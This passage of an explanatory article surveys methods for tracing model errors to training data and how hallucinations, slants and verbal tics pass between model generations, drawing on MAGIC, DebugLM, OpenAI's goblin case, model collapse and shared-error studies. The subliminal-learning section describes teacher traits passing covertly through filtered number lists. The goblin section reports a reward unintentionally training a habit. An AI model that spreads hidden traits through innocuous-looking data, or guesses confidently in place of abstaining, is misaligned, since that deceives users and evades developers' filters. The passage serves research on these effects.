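These results apply to a repeat of the same fine-tuning run, with identical starting weights and the examples in the same order. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *f-INE* that an example may appear critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. So a MAGIC score from an old model is probably a weaker guide to a successor that starts from new random weights.

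MAGIC's predictions also get worse as the share of removed data grows. The formula adds up the effects of removing each example on its own, so it goes wrong when documents repeat each other. For the 500 pages with the wrong birthday, it would add 500 numbers close to zero and predict almost no change. Chang and colleagues suspect a similar problem with very common facts, which a model may learn so early that their gradients have shrunk by the end of training.

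The other obstacle is the computing required. Tracing one answer with MAGIC takes three to five times as much as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to cover how every training example influences many answers.

The method is already practical for fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 130 million tokens, mostly about hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers on the subject. Removing the top 10% and retraining raised the model's loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. A similar experiment on Olmo 3's public fine-tuning examples might help explain why its stories shifted towards female characters.

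### Labels built in during training

A developer can also prepare for tracing before training begins. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each dataset its own tag and trains the model on two versions of every example, one with the ordinary prompt and answer and one with a debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. The trained model answers normally unless a developer adds the marker to a prompt, which makes it add a tag after its answer.

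Mo and colleagues tested this on Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion weights, using five datasets on subjects such as invented authors, medical questions and common misconceptions. The models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, trained to sort answers by dataset, was right about 98% of the time.

The classifier's success shows that the task can be done by recognizing which dataset a text resembles, without a record of how the model learned something. Mo and colleagues argue that their models do more than this, because the models still gave the right tags when the answers were single letters from a multiple-choice list. But the models could still read the question. The researchers also assigned separate tags to 199 invented authors, and their method again did better than ordinary text search, though a question that names the author makes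 the tag much easier to guess.

In another test, each answer combined facts from two sources. Success rates were above 99%, but the researchers sampled ten responses, counted a success if both correct tags appeared anywhere among them, and didn't penalize extra tags.

A tag is therefore a prediction, and the model can get it wrong just as it can get a birthday wrong. Even a tag that correctly names the dataset a question came from doesn't show that the answer would change without that dataset. The method can't be used on a model that has already finished training. The five datasets covered only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method could handle the millions of overlapping sources involved in tagging the websites in a pretraining corpus.

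### What each method needs

| Method | Corpus | Weights | Checkpoints | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | Yes | No | No | An index on 40 terabytes of disk, then seconds per answer |
| DataDignity's ranker | Yes | Yes | No | Training on answers with known sources |
| EK-FAC and TrackStar | Yes | Yes | Final one only | A gradient for every document searched |
| SOURCE | Yes | Yes | Several | Repeating the curvature estimate for each checkpoint |
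| MAGIC | Yes | Yes | Throughout training | Three to five times the cost of training, per answer |
| DebugLM | Yes, with source labels | Yes, during training | No | A second version of every training example |

All the methods in the table need the training corpus, so only the developer can use them on a closed model. Outsiders who download the published weights of a Llama or Qwen model can trace the effects of fine-tuning they do themselves, but not those of the original pretraining. Hohensinner and colleagues conclude that researchers can locate the sources of a model's knowledge only if the developer discloses both the weights and the training data.

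Text matching is the easiest method for a commercial developer to offer because it doesn't involve the model. OpenAI or Anthropic could index their training data and tell users how many documents contain a given sentence. Showing the documents would be more useful but riskier, because it could expose copyrighted and personal material, a problem Liu and colleagues acknowledge with their own tool.

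Without the developer's help, outsiders have only the indirect evidence from public corpora, memorization tests and subsequence tracing.

### Answers with no source document

Hallucinations are particularly hard to trace because there may be no document to find. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to look for the passages behind 1,592 wrong answers from their 8-billion-parameter model. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of those answers weren't really errors. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, while the answer key had only "comedian".

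Most of the passages matched the question or the answer only in part. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the model output "English" instead of "French". One of the most influential passages was a web page that repeated the message "Sorry, this entry is only available in", followed by lists of languages that included English. The page doesn't mention Présent or contain anything false, and deleting it would probably have very little effect.

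The same kind of guess can also be right, as when the model said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, so the model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name. A developer who removed the text behind such guesses could lose correct answers as well as false ones.

Influence methods return a ranked list of training documents even when none of them is the source of the answer. If a model invents a birthday, the list might contain other people's birthdays or pages about people with similar names, and an investigator could easily mistake one of these for the origin of the error. The investigator therefore has to check whether any of the documents states the date.

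An investigator could also use influence functions to find the training examples that made "I don't know" less likely, since *f* can be any output the model assigns a probability to. If the model guesses when it should abstain, those examples may be more useful to find than the origin of "3 July".

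## How errors pass from one model to its successor

A successor can inherit the old model's errors through its training text, even if it keeps none of the old model's weights. Some of that text comes from the old corpus. The old model may have written some of it, either as training examples for its developer or for users who then published it, and other companies' models may have written some too. Errors can also persist if the developer's tests still reward guessing.

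### Old pages in new crawls

Common Crawl's snapshots overlap heavily. The developers of RedPajama-V2, an open web corpus, removed duplicates by starting with the newest snapshot and working backwards. *RedPajama* (2024) reports that older snapshots added fewer and fewer unique documents. A successor trained on recent snapshots is therefore trained on many of the same pages as its predecessor, even if the developer builds the corpus from scratch.

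New snapshots also contain old versions of pages that have since changed. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects what models learn from Wikipedia. They collected a version of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, then calculated how well various open models predicted each month's text. They call the best-predicted month a model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia, which may differ from the cutoff its developer reports.

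The two dates matched for models trained on the Pile, which includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 and relatively little Common Crawl text. RedPajama's models best predicted Wikipedia articles as they stood in mid-2019, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in their corpus were versions from before 2023. An early OLMo model, which trained on 20 Common Crawl snapshots instead of RedPajama's five, had a later effective cutoff.

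Many of the old versions come from other websites that copy Wikipedia. RefinedWeb excludes wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in it, and a Falcon model trained only on RefinedWeb best predicted the versions from around January 2020. Deduplication often missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Deduplicating the Pile also gave a model an earlier effective cutoff, because removing the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia gave more weight to the older copies from Common Crawl.

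Keeping only the most recently crawled copy, as the Olmo 3 team did, should help when successive crawls visit the same page. But if another site copied an article in 2019 and never updated it, that copy gets a new crawl date every time the crawler returns, so it may be the one kept.

Suppose Wikipedia's editors corrected a scientist's birthday in 2021, and a successor's training data contains one corrected copy of the article and five old ones. The successor could easily repeat its predecessor's mistake. The Wikipedia study doesn't test this directly, because predicting an article's wording is different from answering a question about it. An obscure scientist's page also probably has fewer copies than the heavily edited articles in the study.

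Reusing a corpus also carries over its gaps. If neither corpus contains the birthday, both models have to guess or abstain, and their guesses may differ. If both models give the same unusual wrong date, they probably learned it from shared text. Different wrong dates suggest that the birthday is missing from both corpora.

Individual old pages matter less for bias. The pretraining datasets in Ceron and colleagues' political study were similar to one another, so even a different web corpus may leave a slant in place.

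### OpenAI's goblins

A successor can also learn from text that an earlier model wrote during training. The best-documented case is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several GPT models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the model use the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

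Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found most of them in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful with language. These responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

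The instruction to be playful was part of the cause. Another part was a reward that OpenAI had used in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. Its staff used the coding agent Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". So OpenAI had unknowingly been training the model to mention goblins.

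OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. According to OpenAI, reusing the model's answers as training data could amplify the effect. The reward makes creature words more common in the answers, some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them makes creature words even more common.

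GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

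Since GPT-5.5 seems to have a new base model, the habit probably didn't pass through the weights. The fine-tuning examples are a likely route, but OpenAI doesn't report tracing them back to answers that the Nerdy reward had favoured, or retraining GPT-5.5 without them. GPT-5.5's training began before the investigation ended, so it may also have used the old reward. Either explanation, or both, could account for the increase.

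Only OpenAI could have traced the habit this far. Users noticed the goblins, and an outsider could have counted how often they appeared with and without the Nerdy setting. But finding the reward required the answers the model wrote during training and their scores, and following the habit into GPT-5.5 required that model's fine-tuning data. OpenAI publishes none of this. Its public summary for GPT-5.5 names GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data, which suggests a connection between the two models but not a reward for playfulness.

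The investigators also had a distinctive word to search for. A reward that slightly favoured one political party's vocabulary could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice. A reward for confident answers could do the same, and might fill the next model's fine-tuning data with invented dates.

### Copying another model's answers

In distillation, a student model learns from answers written by a teacher model. The student can pick up the teacher's errors or slant, as when Llama and Qwen became more neutral on political questions after training on GPT-3.5's answers. Distillation could also encourage hallucination even when the teacher's answers are correct. A student that learns to give birthdays missing from its own corpus may become more likely to guess birthdays it has never seen.

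Developers can filter out answers that openly express an unwanted view, as the Olmo 3 team tried to do. But Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a preference can pass through data that never mentions it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told the teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned the student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

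The instruction about cats presumably changes the teacher's choice of numbers slightly. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that the effect depends largely on the few tokens that would differ between teachers with different preferences. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a teacher's preference changed the probability of each token in its answers. When the teacher preferred owls, five tokens per answer accounted for about 67% of the total change on average.

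A student model can still pick up its teacher's trait after the most revealing tokens are removed from the training data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of the teacher's trait in the student rose by 2.0 points after training on 10,000 examples and by 8.5 after 60,000. When the researchers excluded the first token in each example where the teacher departed from the student's original prediction, the increases fell to 1.1 and 7.1 points, but the trait still grew strongly with more data.

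Nief and colleagues found that the transfer of animal preferences depends on several conditions:

- **Training method.** It occurred with LoRA but disappeared when they trained all the weights. Even with LoRA, too few or too many added weights made it weak. The best number varied by animal, and a preference for dolphins never transferred.
- **Prompt.** The student usually needed the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. In one setting, a Qwen student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the matching prompt and 12.9% with an empty one. Its rate before training was 8.9%.
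- **Model.** It occurred in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had also found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

If full fine-tuning prevents subliminal learning, the effect matters less for large developers than for people who customize existing models with LoRA. But outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 result depended on LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. In the number-list experiments, the teacher is the same model as the student with an extra instruction, so the results don't show that a trait can pass this way to a successor with a new base model, or from one company's model to another's. The experiments tested preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, and a false fact might not transfer.

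### Model collapse

Models can also train on their predecessors' text because people have published it online. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov et al., 2023) studied what happens when this continues for many generations and named the result model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output becomes repetitive and bears little resemblance to the original data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned each new generation of a small language model on text written by the previous one. They gave every generation the same passage about medieval church towers to continue. The original model wrote about church architecture, with some mistakes. The ninth generation wrote about "black-tailed jackrabbits, white-tailed jackrabbits, blue-tailed jackrabbits" and so on.

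A much simpler model shows how variety gets lost. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 170 cm and a variance of 100 cm² (a standard deviation of 10 cm). The first "model" is the mean and variance of 100 people's heights. The second is the mean and variance of 100 invented heights drawn from the first model, and so on.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. But the mean of a sample is always at least as close to its own members, by this measure, as the true mean is. The calculated variance therefore tends to come out slightly too low. For a sample of *n*, its expected value is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. With 100 people, that is a loss of 1%, and the next generation loses another 1% of what remains. After *k* generations, the expected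 variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

After 100 generations, the variance has fallen to about 37% of the original. About 1 person in 740 in the real population is taller than 2 metres, but in a model with the same mean and 37% of the variance, the proportion is about 1 in 3 million.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, a common correction for this bias, doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any single chain of models still shrinks towards zero. A few chains with very high variance keep the average up. In the height example, half the chains would have less than about 36% of the original variance after 100 generations.

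Suresh and colleagues also find that collapse takes roughly *n* generations, where *n* is the sample size, so it is slow when samples are large. Rare items disappear much sooner. In their analysis, a model learns only how often each word occurs, then generates a new corpus of the same size for its successor. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original corpus has about a 63% chance of surviving the first generation and a 16% chance of surviving ten. A word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance of surviving ten generations. Real language models learn more than word frequencies, but the result suggests that facts stated only once would be among the first to disappear.

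### Keeping the original data

In all of these examples, each generation trains only on text from the one before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unrealistic, because old web pages don't disappear when someone trains a new model. They studied what happens when each generation's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it.

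In the height example, the second generation's invented heights are then only half of the data, the third's are a third, and so on. The loss of variance shrinks with the square of that share:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{400}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{900}\right)\cdots\approx 0.984$$

The expected variance therefore never falls below about 98.4% of the original, however long the process continues. The same figure follows from a general formula by Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*:

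$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after *k* generations is *k* times the first generation's error. If each generation's data are added to the earlier data, the error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*² times the first, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first if the data are replaced and 1.63 times if they accumulate.

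They found the same contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million weights. Models trained only on the previous generation's stories became steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When the researchers kept all the earlier data, the models' predictions stayed as accurate or improved slightly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so in this experiment keeping a fixed set of original data was enough to prevent the decline, even though no human had written it.

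This is a convincing reply to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it mostly concerns average error. In the same paper, an image model trained on photographs of faces stopped generating details such as glasses even when the researchers kept the original photographs. That looks like the early loss of rare content that Shumailov and colleagues described.

Developers also can't train on an ever-growing dataset. Kazdan and colleagues therefore kept all the data but trained each generation on a random sample of fixed size. These models did worse than models trained on all the data but better than models trained after new data replaced the old, and their error usually levelled off. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the original data remain.

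Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. *Position* (2025) found at least eight across 28 papers. Someone who defines it as the loss of rare content and someone who defines it as unlimited growth in average error can reach opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

When several models train on each other's output, whether a model collapses depends on where the text originally comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model supplying it draws only on stable sources, but can collapse if even some of its data comes from an unstable source.

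Keeping old data prevents rare facts from disappearing, but it equally preserves particular errors, such as those in a 2019 copy of an outdated article and any falsehoods that earlier models added to the web.

### How much of the web models now write

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of Common Crawl's pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. They ran two detection programs on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots going back to 2019. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the researchers estimated these error rates from labelled texts and from pages that predate ChatGPT, then corrected for them. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

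These are shares of pages with at least 500 characters of main text, not shares of a model's training data. They include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, which may contain no new falsehoods. Developers' filters could raise or lower the share of AI text that reaches the training data. AI text is less common on government and university sites, so favouring those sites would lower the share. But Olmo 3's quality filter was trained partly on conversations with chatbots, and such a filter may well favour pages written in a chatbot's style.

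The height example roughly shows how such a share might matter. Turgeman and Tirer studied a version in which each new batch mixes real and invented data, with no labels to tell them apart. The estimates still approach the true values as long as a fixed share of each batch, however small, is real. They improve as fast as possible when less than half of each batch is invented. Above half, they improve more slowly as the invented share grows.

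A share of 24% is well below half, but it covers every page in the snapshot, including those written before chatbots existed, so the share among newly written pages is probably higher. Web pages also aren't independent samples from a normal distribution, which further weakens the comparison.

AI text is most common where a false statement is least likely to be contradicted. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how well connected they are to the rest of the web. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central, which include small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. A separate audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025 detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local outlets. Pages like these are often the only source for a fact, such as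 who chairs a town's historical society. If AI text on the society's own website gives the wrong name, the next model's training data may contain no page with the right one.

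## What comparisons of successive models show

Comparing the error rates of two successive models doesn't show whether errors persisted. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 factual questions wrong and its successor gets 50 wrong. The successor may have corrected all 100 mistakes and made 50 new ones, or corrected 50 and repeated the other 50. Errors persisted only in the second case, although the error rate halved in both.

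### Persistent rates and persistent errors

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the successor would miss 5% of the 100 questions that the old model missed, the same rate as on the others, so they would share 5 mistakes. Sharing 45 would be far more than expected by chance and would suggest that the successor inherited mistakes from the old model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. If the models' error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of questions that both get wrong is

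$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, they will both be wrong 0.5% of the time when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero, and at most 5% of the time, the smaller of the two rates. If they share 45 mistakes in 1,000, ρ is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for these error rates.

An overlap above chance doesn't prove inheritance, because some questions are hard for every model. Suppose that all the mistakes are among 200 questions about obscure people. If the old model misses half of these and its successor misses a quarter, they would share 25 mistakes even if neither had influenced the other. A better baseline is an unrelated model about as accurate as the successor. If that model shares 25 of the old model's mistakes and the successor shares 45, something other than difficulty must explain the other 20, such as reused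 text or weights.

It also matters whether the two models give the same wrong answer. If both guess a birthday at random and both are wrong, their dates will match about once in 364 times, so a repeated wrong date is good evidence of a common source. A match is weaker evidence on a multiple-choice question with four options, where random wrong answers match a third of the time. A model that is guessing may also give different answers to the same question. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. If researchers ask each version only once, different answers can therefore look like a change in knowledge when neither version knows the fact.

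*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes a direct measure of persistence called backward error compatibility, which is the probability that an error made after an update is not new. In the opening example, it would be 90% if the models shared 45 mistakes and 10% if they shared 5. Developers usually publish error rates instead.

### Errors that different models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. In a second dataset of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

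Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when different companies had developed them. A Llama 3.1 model and a Llama 3.2 model gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues think this is because Meta built the newer model, which can also read images, on the older text-only one. This suggests that reusing a model's weights can preserve nearly all of its particular mistakes.

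Some of these shared mistakes come from errors in the test, so retraining the models won't remove them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a popular test, on which all 37 models in the study were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer. In six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

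Gorbett and colleagues compared models within and across families by training simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. They then looked for false claims that two models both accepted. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the number of shared errors differed little: two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and two from different families 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they were related.

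In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) put 827 questions in Arabic to 17 models and had people check the free-form answers for hallucinations. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The table converts their scores for four pairs into shares of all the questions and adds the overlap expected by chance.

| Pair of models | Hallucination rates | Both wrong by chance | Both wrong in the test |
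|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B and 235B | 61% and 59% | 37% | 50% |
| Grok 4 without and with reasoning | 65% and 53% | 35% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | 58% and 55% | 32% | 45% |
| Claude Opus and Sonnet | 33% and 36% | 12% | 26% |

The two Claude models share more than twice as many errors as expected by chance. The researchers kept many of the questions because several models had already hallucinated on them, which probably explains part of the overlap. Most of these pairs are also siblings rather than successive versions.

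Alansari and Luqman conclude that GPT-5 hallucinates on a more distinctive set of questions, because its overlap with most other models is low, often below 35%. But their measure almost guarantees a low overlap for an accurate model. GPT-5 hallucinated on 25% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on 80%, so their overlap couldn't exceed 31% even if o3 had hallucinated on every question that GPT-5 did.

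Invented names are a stricter test than missed questions because two models have to produce the same falsehood. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models from four companies about 40,000 programming requests each and checked their answers for software packages that don't exist. All five models invented the same 104 names. An earlier version of the paper reported 127, but 26 of those came from correct code that referred to a real package by a different name.

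*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found something similar for the programming language Rust. 55% of the invented module names appeared in more than one model's output, compared with only 25% of the other invented items. The paper suggests that this overlap occurs because the models' training data have the same gaps. Several models could also independently make up the same plausible name because software names follow conventions.

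That explanation is weaker when the shared error has a published source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions about official texts that had contained a serious error and were later corrected. Each question had one answer in the original text and another in the corrected one. Five models, answering from memory, gave neither version in 57% of their answers. When they gave one of the two, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time. On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous version.

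Overall, the models gave the erroneous version in 19% of their answers. All five gave it on three of the 59 questions, compared with an expected 0.02 questions if each model had given it independently at that rate on every question. The most likely explanation is that the uncorrected text is more common than the correction in all five training corpora. A successor trained on the same web pages would probably make the same mistake.

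### The same questions across versions

A few studies test successive versions of a model on the same questions. Snoswell and colleagues tracked a single phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", which appeared in OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Studies with many questions have mostly looked for new errors rather than errors that persist from earlier versions.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of small open-weight models, such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. In the five main pairs, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each newer version got some questions wrong that the older one had answered correctly. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of short programming tasks,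 the older models each solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those.

Many of the lost answers to multiple-choice questions may have been lucky guesses. Sheng and Lu found that in random pairs of one lost and one kept answer from MMLU-Pro, the older model had been less confident about the lost one 74% to 84% of the time. For programming tasks, its confidence predicted losses much less well. Some turnover is also unavoidable because, as *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* notes from earlier research, even two models that differ only in their random starting weights get different items wrong.

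*MUSCLE* (2024), which examined updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2, found that updates with smaller overall gains introduced more errors on questions the older model had answered correctly. So a small improvement in the overall error rate can hide a large change in which questions a model gets wrong.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) comes closest to testing inheritance. Li asked 201 models roughly 1,300 factual questions of increasing obscurity and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer about a rare fact. Combined with which rare facts both models knew, this measure could distinguish models that share weights, models with related post-training, and models retrained in full. The method also worked on closed models.

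Such a test can work only if reusing weights preserves more of a model's wrong answers than retraining from scratch does. This is consistent with the earlier point that a new base model will probably guess differently about a fact missing from both the old and new corpora. But Li's test concentrates on rare facts, where models guess most, so it provides little evidence about falsehoods that many web pages repeat. A full retrain could change most of the guesses and still leave the model repeating those falsehoods.

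For about three years, Li has also asked newly released models about the same annual hacking contest, run by a Chinese university's Linux user group. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 19 real ones from 2023. These models come from different companies, so they aren't successive versions of one model, but the comparison shows that a hallucination about an obscure subject can disappear as models learn more.

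However, more knowledge may require larger models. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, Li found no clear improvement over time in recall of rare facts after accounting for model size. If a new version hallucinates much less about rare facts than an old version of the same size, it has probably learned to abstain more often.

### Hallucination rates by version

Most published comparisons report only error rates, which have generally fallen, but with some large reversals. In OpenAI's own tests in 2025, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. Alansari and Luqman found rates of 41% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3 and 25% for GPT-5.

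*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested how often models invent references for academic writing. OpenAI's small models improved greatly, but Anthropic's became somewhat worse. More recently, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell by about two thirds from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
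|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, questions about public figures | o1: 16% | o3: 33% |
| HalluScore, questions in Arabic | GPT-4o: 41% | o3: 80% |
| HalluScore, questions in Arabic | o3: 80% | GPT-5: 25% |
| Invented academic references | GPT-4o mini: 45.3% | GPT-5 mini: 11.4% |
| Invented academic references | Claude Haiku 3.5: 48.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 56.8% |
| OpenAI, tests for the GPT-6 Astra release | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% |

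Each row compares two models on the same test, but the rows can't be joined into one series. For example, GPT-5 mini's 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.2% aren't evidence that OpenAI's models stopped improving in between, because one figure is for academic references and the other comes from a different test. *HalluHard* (2026), which tests models in multi-turn conversations, found that GPT-5.2, an intermediate version, hallucinated substantially less than GPT-5.

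Even figures for the same model can differ between a company's own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, warns that scores for an older model may come from a later version of that model than the one tested at launch. OpenAI also changes its questions and graders over time, and says that safety scores in earlier reports generally aren't directly comparable with the new ones. Anyone who compares successive models using the score in each system card could therefore mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

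Invented package names are one of the few errors that researchers have retested on newer models with the same prompts. In a 2024 study, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the package names in their code, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.6%. Churilov reused prompts from that study on five newer models and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The only open-weight model among them, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, compared with an average of 21.7% for open-weight models in the 2024 study.

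The best rate has hardly changed in two years, although the worst has improved. The rate therefore appears to persist, but this doesn't show whether the same invented names recur. In 2024, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the models tested, and Churilov's comparison doesn't track individual names from an old version to its successor.

The Haiku result also shows how much a hallucination rate depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more than half of its academic references, but it had the lowest hallucination rate, under 30%, among the models that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tested on short factual questions. A model may well decline a direct question that it can't answer but still supply references when asked for a list.

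### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses an unusual definition of the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience. It leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly and calculates what share of the rest it answers wrongly:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{abstained}}$$

This rate measures how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer. A model that knows almost every answer can still have a high rate if it guesses at the few it doesn't know.

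In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Fable's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly, is therefore about 57% (12 of 21 percentage points).

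LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. It presumably knows few of the answers and abstains on most of the questions. Someone choosing a model by hallucination rate alone could end up with one that rarely answers.

The definition of hallucination rate matters even more when comparing versions. In the following invented example, the successor gives half as many wrong answers as the old model, but its rate goes up under Artificial Analysis' definition.

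| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Successor | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 75% |

Both rates are accurate. The successor states fewer falsehoods, which is what matters to most users, but it has become more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. The second rate can also rise without the model giving more wrong answers, because answering more questions correctly shrinks the denominator.

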